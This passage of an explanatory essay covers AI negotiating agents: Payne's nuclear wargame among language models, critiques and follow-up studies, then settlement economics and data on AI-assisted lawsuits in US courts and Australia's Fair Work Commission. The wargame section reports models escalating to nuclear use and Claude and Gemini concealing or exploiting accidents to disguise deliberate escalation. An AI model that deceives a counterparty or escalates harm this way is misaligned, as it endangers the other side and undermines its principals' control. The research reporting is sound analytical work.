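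The 95% figure counts games, which makes nuclear use sound more frequent than it was. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of the study published on the forum LessWrong, notes that even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or worse in at most 11% of its actions. The two figures are compatible because an average game lasted about 16 turns, which gave the two models about 32 chances between them. If each model chose nuclear use 11% of the time, independently of earlier turns, the probability that at least one did so during a game would be 1 − 0.89³², or about 98%. The count by game is the one that matters for a nuclear crisis, but the count by action is more informative about a tendency that might carry over to other disputes.

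Threats mostly failed to make the other side back down. It de-escalated only 25% of the time after a move at the nuclear level, and only 18% of the time after a move at or above the tactical threshold. Finding the threats credible did not help either. When Claude played itself, each side judged the other's threats to be credible, yet the game went nuclear on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. GPT-5.2 also found its own copy credible, but it played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The action an agent is credibly committed to evidently matters more than whether the other side believes the commitment.

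GPT-5.2 escalated much more when it faced a deadline. It crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. It lost every open-ended game against another model, but won six of the eight with a deadline. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of their storylines, since two of the four deadline scenarios involved an imminent first strike or the overthrow of the government. But GPT-5.2 also crossed the threshold in the scenario closest to a commercial dispute, a contest over mining permits that expired on a fixed date.

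An evaluation that covered only talks without a deadline would have made GPT-5.2 look like the cautious model. A firm could similarly misjudge its negotiator if it tests it without a deadline and then uses it to settle a strike before midnight.

### Accidents that only one side knows about

Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5–15% chance that the simulation would replace it with one that was one to three steps more severe. The side that had the accident knew about it, but the other side saw only the attack.

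With a 10% chance of an accident per action, two sides that stay at the nuclear level for ten turns have an 88% chance of at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). In Payne's tournament, 86% of the games had one.

The side that had the accident could have said so publicly, but sometimes it saw a way to use the accident instead. In one case, Claude reasoned that its opponent might think the accident was part of a deliberate strategy, which would give cover for the real escalation Claude was about to order. Gemini planned to use an accident to look more reckless than it was. In the shopkeepers' dispute, party 2's agent would be doing something similar if it realised that a computer fault had frightened the other side and decided to keep quiet about the fault.

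Even an honest explanation might not have worked, because a party that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident. People get around this partly by backing up their explanation with something a deliberate attacker would be unlikely to do, such as paying for the damage at once.

The accidents also inflated the headline results. Only three games ended in all-out nuclear war, and in two of them GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action, which the simulation raised to the maximum. The LessWrong critique counts 46 accidents over the 21 games and objects that they could only make an action more severe and that each model's totals include them. On that reading, GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, and Gemini chose it once.

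That criticism is fair when applied to claims about the models' intent, but it does less to weaken claims about outcomes, because most real accidents in a tense dispute make things worse. For example, a payment is more likely to go missing than to be sent twice by mistake.

### Did the models escalate, or did the game?

Several of Payne's rules made peace difficult. A game ended only when one side gained enough territory, one side surrendered, both launched everything at once, or time ran out. The two leaders could not divide the disputed territory, trade it for something else or sign a treaty, and one side's gain was always the other's loss, so they could not make the kind of deal that would have given the shopkeepers 70 points each. A leader who proposed a ceasefire would have lost ground if the other side kept fighting.

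The rules also favoured crossing the nuclear threshold, because a threat to destroy cities gained little extra territory until either side had used a tactical nuclear weapon. After that, the threat had its full effect.

The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, Payne told the model that the side that hesitated faced annihilation and that success required decisive nuclear action. In another, allies would desert a leader who appeared weak. A model that followed these prompts was playing its assigned role, so its refusal to concede a symbolic point is less surprising.

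League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, used a different design, in which models played Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. The models could set their own goals and describe their moves freely, and they avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides still found ways to avoid war. In the third version, Red had the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and this time the models used nuclear weapons.

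League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the goals a game sets, not from the models' disposition. They ran each version only a few times, and their games differed from Payne's in two ways, because players had no set goals and could choose their moves freely, so they can't say which difference mattered. They propose a test of a few hundred runs that would keep one model and one scenario fixed and vary only whether players have set goals and whether they choose moves from a menu.

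Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute escalation to the models' training text. As League and Dawson quote them, that text is full of coercive strategy and deterrence theory and has much less about de-escalation. League and Dawson have some evidence that models also repeat the history in their training text. In their simulations of the Napoleonic wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the state of the game. A model that follows Cold War patterns in a nuclear scenario might behave quite differently in a quarrel over a late delivery, where it would draw on commercial correspondence.

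Comparisons with people give mixed results. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) recounts an earlier wargame that presented a fictional US–China crisis to 107 national security experts and to language models. The wargame found that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and depended heavily on changes in the scenario. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes other AI simulations in which escalation often stayed limited and the usual endings were stalemates, pauses or hard bargaining. Its author drew similar conclusions from tabletop exercises with people.

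The models' choices are also unstable. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reviews earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the decision. Some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. A single escalation rate therefore doesn't describe a model well. Chance could also have strongly affected Payne's results, because they come from only 21 games, with just six between each pair of rival models.

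### What carries over to a negotiation

The agents in these experiments worked under different conditions from ordinary AI negotiators. Payne's models played leaders, with no principal to consult and nobody to overrule them. The agents on Anthropic's shared machine didn't know about one another. A negotiator knows from the start that the other side has an agent with different instructions, which removes the misunderstanding that started most of the trouble. Commercial disputes also have courts, contracts and insurance, which make a first strike less profitable and a mistake easier to repair.

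One could reply that delegated conflict becomes dangerous in precisely these conditions. Suppose a factory tells its agent to get a shipment by Friday and to cancel other orders if the supplier stalls. The supplier tells its agent to release nothing until the money arrives. On Thursday night, a fault at the bank delays the payment. Neither agent can see the other's instructions, both principals are asleep, and each agent has the power to do harm and a deadline that seems to justify it. If researchers removed all of these features to make their tests more typical, they would mainly learn that agents behave well when there is little cause for conflict.

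The reply is good on severity, but it doesn't show that such situations are common. It also doesn't support findings that depend on agreement being impossible, as it was for Payne's leaders, because the factory and the supplier can still settle.

League and Dawson's third game was small, but it may be the most relevant of all because almost any principal might write the instruction that preceded the nuclear strikes. People hire a negotiator to resolve a dispute on their terms. In Project Deal, telling agents to bargain aggressively had little detectable effect, but the worst those agents could do was decline to trade. An order to win might have much larger effects on an agent that can also punish the other side for refusing.

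Principals can control some of this through a mandate that lets an agent make offers freely but requires approval before it does anything that damages the other side. In the shopkeepers' case, party 1's agent was 69% sure of an attack after the failed login. Waiting in silence would bring party 1 about 21.5 points on average, and locking the accounts would bring 10 once the other side retaliated. If the approval rule prompted a quick phone call between the shopkeepers that established the truth before anyone acted, party 1 would get 70 points when the fault was innocent and 10 when it wasn't, or about 28.5 on average.

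The shopkeepers have to be reached before an attack happens, which may be difficult if the agents act within seconds and the shopkeepers take hours to answer their phones. A pause that binds both agents would solve this, since neither would lose by waiting. In Anthropic's experiment, the agents that made peace often asked for a human to step in, but usually after they had done the damage. A shared rule could require an agent to ask as soon as it first finds its work undone.

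## Does cheaper bargaining bring more settlements or more disputes?

AI affects how many disputes people have, as well as how their negotiators behave once talks begin. A chatbot now takes a few minutes to write a demand letter, contract or court claim that might have taken a lawyer several hours. Whether this leads to more settlements or more disputes depends on which costs fall.

The economist Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) makes the best-known argument that cheap bargaining reduces conflict. Suppose a bakery's machinery wakes a neighbour every morning. The neighbour would pay up to $500 for quiet, and quieter machinery would cost the bakery $300. If the law allows the noise, the neighbour can pay the bakery $400 to replace the machinery, leaving each $100 better off. If the law gives the neighbour a right to quiet, the bakery replaces the machinery anyway, because buying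 the neighbour's permission would cost more. The noise stops in both cases, and the law determines only who pays.

That conclusion depends on bargaining being cheap. If the law allows the noise and each side has to spend $150 on lawyers to reach an agreement, they would spend $300 to gain $200, so the noise continues. With AI agents that cost $5 each, the deal is worth making. (The two could still lose it by bluffing about their limits, as the buyer and seller of the camera did.)

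*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) applies Coase's ideas to AI agents. Much of the cost of using a market is human labour, such as finding prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. AI agents could do this very cheaply. They can also hold many negotiations at once and keep them going for longer, because they need computing power rather than anyone's time. An agent might start haggling in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027.

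Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to take on tasks that nobody would have attempted before, but warn that choices that make sense for each user can be bad for everyone. For example, when AI makes it easy to write tailored job applications, employers may receive so many that they find it harder to pick the right candidate.

Walmart's automated talks with suppliers, which its staff could not have held themselves, illustrate the optimistic argument. Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues (2022) report in *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Harvard Business Review) that a chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers in a pilot, against a target of 20%. The talks took 11 days on average, and Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending involved. Walmart's saving may be its suppliers' loss, so these figures don't show how much joint gain the deals created.

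Walmart and its suppliers were looking for a deal, but people already in a dispute can also fight, and AI makes both bargaining and fighting cheaper.

### When fighting costs less

Economists usually explain settlements by comparing what each side expects from a trial. In the standard model, J is the amount the court will award if the claimant wins. The claimant estimates the chance of that at p, and the defendant estimates it at q. A trial would cost the claimant C and the defendant D, and each side pays its own costs, as is usual in the United States.

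The claimant expects pJ − C from a trial and won't settle for less. The defendant expects a trial to cost qJ + D and won't pay more. They can settle if:

pJ − C ≤ qJ + D

This is the same as:

(p − q)J ≤ C + D

The two sides can settle only if the amount they save by not fighting is at least as large as the gap between the awards they expect. Suppose a builder sues a customer for $10,000.

| Builder's estimate of winning | Customer's estimate of the builder winning | Cost of fighting, each | Builder accepts at least | Customer pays at most | Can they settle? |
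|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | $2,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 | Yes |
| 70% | 40% | $1,000 | $6,000 | $5,000 | No |
| 60% | 50% | $1,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 | Yes |

Halving the cost of a trial eliminates the range of settlements that both sides would accept, even though neither side has become angrier or less reasonable. They had been willing to settle partly because a trial was expensive. If their estimates of the trial's outcome move closer together, they can settle again even at the lower trial cost.

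Coase's argument is about the cost of settlement talks, which this model leaves out. In the table's first row, settling saves the two sides a combined $1,000, after allowing for their different expectations. Settling would still be worthwhile if the talks cost $50, but not if they cost $1,200. AI therefore encourages settlement by making talks cheaper and discourages it by making trials cheaper.

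AI can also change each side's estimate of its odds. Honest assessments from a good model may lead both sides to similar estimates, while sycophantic advice may make both overconfident.

### Claims that used to be too small

Cheaper litigation also affects whether people make claims at all. Suppose a customer paid $1,500 for a useless boiler repair and has a 60% chance of getting the money back in court. The claim is worth $900 on average. If pursuing it would cost $2,000, the customer should give up, and a repair firm that knows this can ignore the complaint. If AI reduces the customer's cost to $500, the claim is worth $400 after costs, and the threat to sue becomes believable.

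The settlement then depends heavily on the firm's own costs. If the firm thinks the customer has a 50% chance of winning and would still spend $2,000 on its defence, it should be willing to pay up to $2,750 to avoid a trial, so the customer could get back more than the repair cost. If AI also reduces the firm's cost to $500, the firm should pay no more than $1,250.

AI has created a legal dispute here, which isn't necessarily bad, because the customer had lost $1,500 and otherwise had no realistic way to recover it. But lower costs also make weak claims worth bringing. A claimant with a 10% chance of winning $10,000 can expect $1,000 on average from a trial, which justifies spending $500 but not $2,000. A count of new claims doesn't show how many come from people like the customer with the useless repair and how many come from claimants hoping to be paid to drop a weak claim.

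### More people suing without lawyers

The most detailed figures come from American federal courts, where people can sue without a lawyer. The figures cover people who may have used AI to write a claim, not AI negotiators acting for them, but we can still use them to test what happens when legal work gets cheaper.

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, analysed official records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For almost two decades, about 11% of cases had at least one party without a lawyer. The share rose to 14.5% in the 2024 fiscal year and 16.8% in 2025. Such cases averaged 23,210 a year up to 2022 and reached 41,490 in 2025. The number of cases with lawyers did not fall, so self-representation did not simply replace paid representation.

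Nearly all the growth came from people bringing claims. The number of plaintiffs suing without a lawyer almost doubled, while the number of defendants without one fell slightly. The share of self-represented cases rose sharply in areas such as civil rights and foreclosure, where much of the work is organising the facts clearly. It barely changed in more specialised areas, such as patents.

If cheaper litigation had made people much less willing to settle, the share of cases ending in settlement should have fallen. Shah and Levy compared self-represented cases that ended within 180 days of filing:

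| How the case ended | Before late 2022 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement | about 20% | 23% |
| Dismissal by a judge | about 60% | 63% |
| Judgment against the self-represented party | 19% | 13% |
| Judgment for the self-represented party | under 1% | under 1% |

Settlements in these cases rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900 by the spring of 2025, and dismissals rose from roughly 1,200 to more than 2,500. The ratio of settlements to dismissals stayed nearly the same.

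The comparison leaves out slower cases, which might be the ones that AI has made harder to settle. But the share of self-represented cases that end within 180 days has hardly changed, so there is no sign yet that more cases are taking longer than that.

The cases do involve more paperwork. By the second quarter of 2025, a self-represented case generated 23.3 entries in the court's records in its first 180 days, up from 16.9. Entries in cases with lawyers also rose, from 18.2 to 22.5. Because there were also more self-represented cases, their total entries per court rose by 158%. Cheaper documents therefore don't necessarily make a dispute cheaper. If a party must handle 38% more documents, the cost of each one must fall by more than 28% before the party saves money.

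### Do AI-drafted claims do worse?

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) looked for signs of AI use by scoring complaints from people without lawyers on three features common in AI writing: even sentence lengths, frequent use of certain words and a varied vocabulary. Some people wrote that way before ChatGPT, so the study subtracted the earlier rate. The remainder was 13.9% of complaints filed since ChatGPT's release, excluding those on a court's standard form.

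The flagged complaints looked more professional, with 37% more legal citations per thousand words than unflagged ones from the same period. Yet judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. The flagged cases also ended more often before the defendant had answered (47.8%, compared with 39.0%). Their win rate was no better, although only 47 of them had a clear judgment for either side.

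AI may have encouraged people to bring weaker claims, or it may have produced worse complaints for equally good claims. Plaintiffs who had not appeared before also filed a larger share of the flagged complaints in the sample (79.4%) than of the others (70.2%), and these newcomers might do worse with or without AI.

These results are compatible with the stable outcomes Shah and Levy found. If about 14% of complaints are 7.5 percentage points more likely to fail, the overall dismissal rate rises by only about one percentage point.

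### Other explanations for the American rise

Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the increase. Everyone gained access to the new models at about the same time, so there is no comparable group without them.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* suggests that economic hardship could explain much of the increase in claimants without lawyers. American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who can't pay their debts get sued and can't afford lawyers. But this would mainly increase the number of defendants without lawyers, which fell. Cohen-Sasson also found that the share of self-represented cases with a fee waiver, which courts give to people who can't afford the filing fee, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. The extra claimants therefore don't seem to come mainly from the poorest households.

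Georgetown Law also points to federal agencies' retreat from enforcing consumer and civil-rights law in 2025, which may have left more people to sue for themselves. That could explain part of the large rise in 2025, but not the rise to 14.5% in the previous fiscal year, which ended before the change of administration.

Its other objection is that AI-text detectors are unreliable and that the benchmark Shah and Levy used did not include legal documents. Their detector flagged 18% of a sample of complaints from early 2026, which included some by lawyers. But it flagged only one of 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, so false alarms are unlikely to explain much of the increase. AI is probably the main reason for the rise in self-representation, though nobody has measured its exact contribution.

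### Australia's workplace tribunal

Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles unfair-dismissal claims and other workplace disputes, has seen a similar surge. According to its *General Manager statement* (2026), it received 44,039 applications in the ten months to April 2026, almost as many as the record 44,075 it received in the whole of the previous financial year. At that pace, the full-year total would be about 20% higher. The Commission expected its total workload to have grown by more than 70% in three years.

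Dismissal disputes grew especially fast. Unfair-dismissal applications in January 2026 were 38% above the three-year average for that month, according to a message about the tribunal's workload published by DEWR, the federal employment department. Applications under general protections, a related law on workplace rights, were 78% higher than in January 2025.

The tribunal's president, Adam Hatcher, mainly blames AI for the growth in cases. Reforms since 2022 have also given the tribunal more kinds of cases, but HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent?* reports that Hatcher attributes the growth to its traditional dismissal claims. He also rules out changes in the labour market. The general manager's statement lists other difficulties for the tribunal, namely budget constraints, several major cases and about 1,400 extra rulings that resulted from a court decision.

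The tribunal commissioned a survey of 408 applicants, and about 40% said they had used AI to prepare or manage their case, according to HRD's *Fair Work Commission sets new rules for AI use in cases*. If applications grew from 100 to 170 and 40% of the 170 came from AI users, the other 102 would have come from people who didn't use AI. AI could therefore account for nearly all the growth, but only if almost none of its users would have applied without it.

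This check is rough because workload and applications differ and people may under-report their use of AI. Tribunal members noticed signs of AI use by at least one side in 50–75% of their recent cases.

The research also suggests how AI leads to more claims. According to the summary in Wolters Kluwer's *Beware of using AI when preparing FWC cases* (2026), AI makes applying easier and less stressful, explains the procedure and assesses people's chances. It also redirects people who don't qualify for an unfair-dismissal claim to general protections claims.

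Hatcher, quoted in iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*, considers it a win for access to justice when a dismissed worker can learn within minutes that the tribunal exists and that they have 21 days to apply. He is less sure of the benefit when AI invents facts to support a weak claim.

AI may also have made some of these disputes harder to settle. HRD reports that people who accepted AI's answers without checking them were more likely to bring weak claims and expect too large a settlement. Careful users checked the answers and asked the AI to argue the other side. In the settlement model, users who don't check have a higher p, while careful users may bring theirs closer to the employer's q.

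It is unclear whether fewer Australian disputes now settle. HRD's *Surging Fair Work claims leave employers at a disadvantage* says more than 90% of matters ended in conciliation without a decision, but it gives no earlier figure for comparison, and the 90% figure appears to come from a newspaper opinion piece rather than the tribunal.

The tribunal is also trying to make settlement easier. In a pilot, its staff aim to contact both sides within 14 days, often before the employer has filed a response, and hold a formal conference only if needed. Early results suggest many cases can end quickly this way. Since 20 October 2026, parties have also had to disclose their use of AI and check what it wrote, according to the Fair Work Commission's *Use of AI in Commission cases* (2026). Checking takes some effort, so the requirement may deter a few careless claims as well as correct errors in others.

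### Complaints outside the courts

Evidence about ombudsmen and customer-service departments is much weaker. The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload* mentions similar patterns at Australia's financial complaints authority and New Zealand's Tenancy Tribunal.

An anecdote in The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?* shows how the same thing could happen to a company. The columnist's AI assistant found a cheaper internet plan and offered to phone the provider's retention team, which tries to stop customers from leaving. A company can afford to give discounts to the few people who will spend an hour on the phone asking for one. If every customer's agent calls, the company may have to lower its prices, end the discount or use its own agent to refuse requests.

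Fast replies can also raise the other side's legal costs. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* describes opponents who answered court filings within an hour. Someone who pays a lawyer to read every reply could spend more on such a case than before, even though AI has made it cheaper for the person writing the replies.

### Which cost has fallen most?

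From the data, AI seems to have mainly made it easier to start a claim. This would explain why the number of American claims rose so much while the share that settled hardly changed. Once people have filed a complaint, the effort of writing it is already spent, so it no longer affects the settlement they will accept. Easier drafting can therefore bring in more claims without making each one harder to settle.

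The settlement rate could also stay steady while one side's costs fall and the other's rise. In the builder's dispute, suppose AI reduces the builder's cost of fighting from $2,000 to $500, but the customer's cost rises from $2,000 to $3,000 because there are far more documents to handle. With the original estimates of 70% and 40%, the builder will now accept no less than $6,500 and the customer will pay up to $7,000. They can still settle, but the midpoint between those amounts has risen from $5,500 to $6,750. To detect this, researchers would have to compare settlement amounts as well as settlement rates.

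AI's effect on the two sides' estimates is less certain. The Australian research suggests that it makes some claimants overconfident, but the American figures show no general fall in settlements. Smaller claims could mask the effect of overconfidence in those figures, because disagreement about the odds matters less when less money is at stake. If the builder were claiming $2,000 instead of $10,000, the gap between 70% and 40% would be worth only $600, and even the lower trial costs of $1,000 each would leave plenty of room to settle.

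The least well measured effect of AI negotiators is on the cost of settling a dispute. Walmart's pilot shows that automated talks can produce supply deals, but not that they can settle a claim between people who blame each other. A tribunal could test whether they can by offering AI negotiators to both sides in a random half of its new cases, then comparing how many cases in each half settle, how quickly and for how much.
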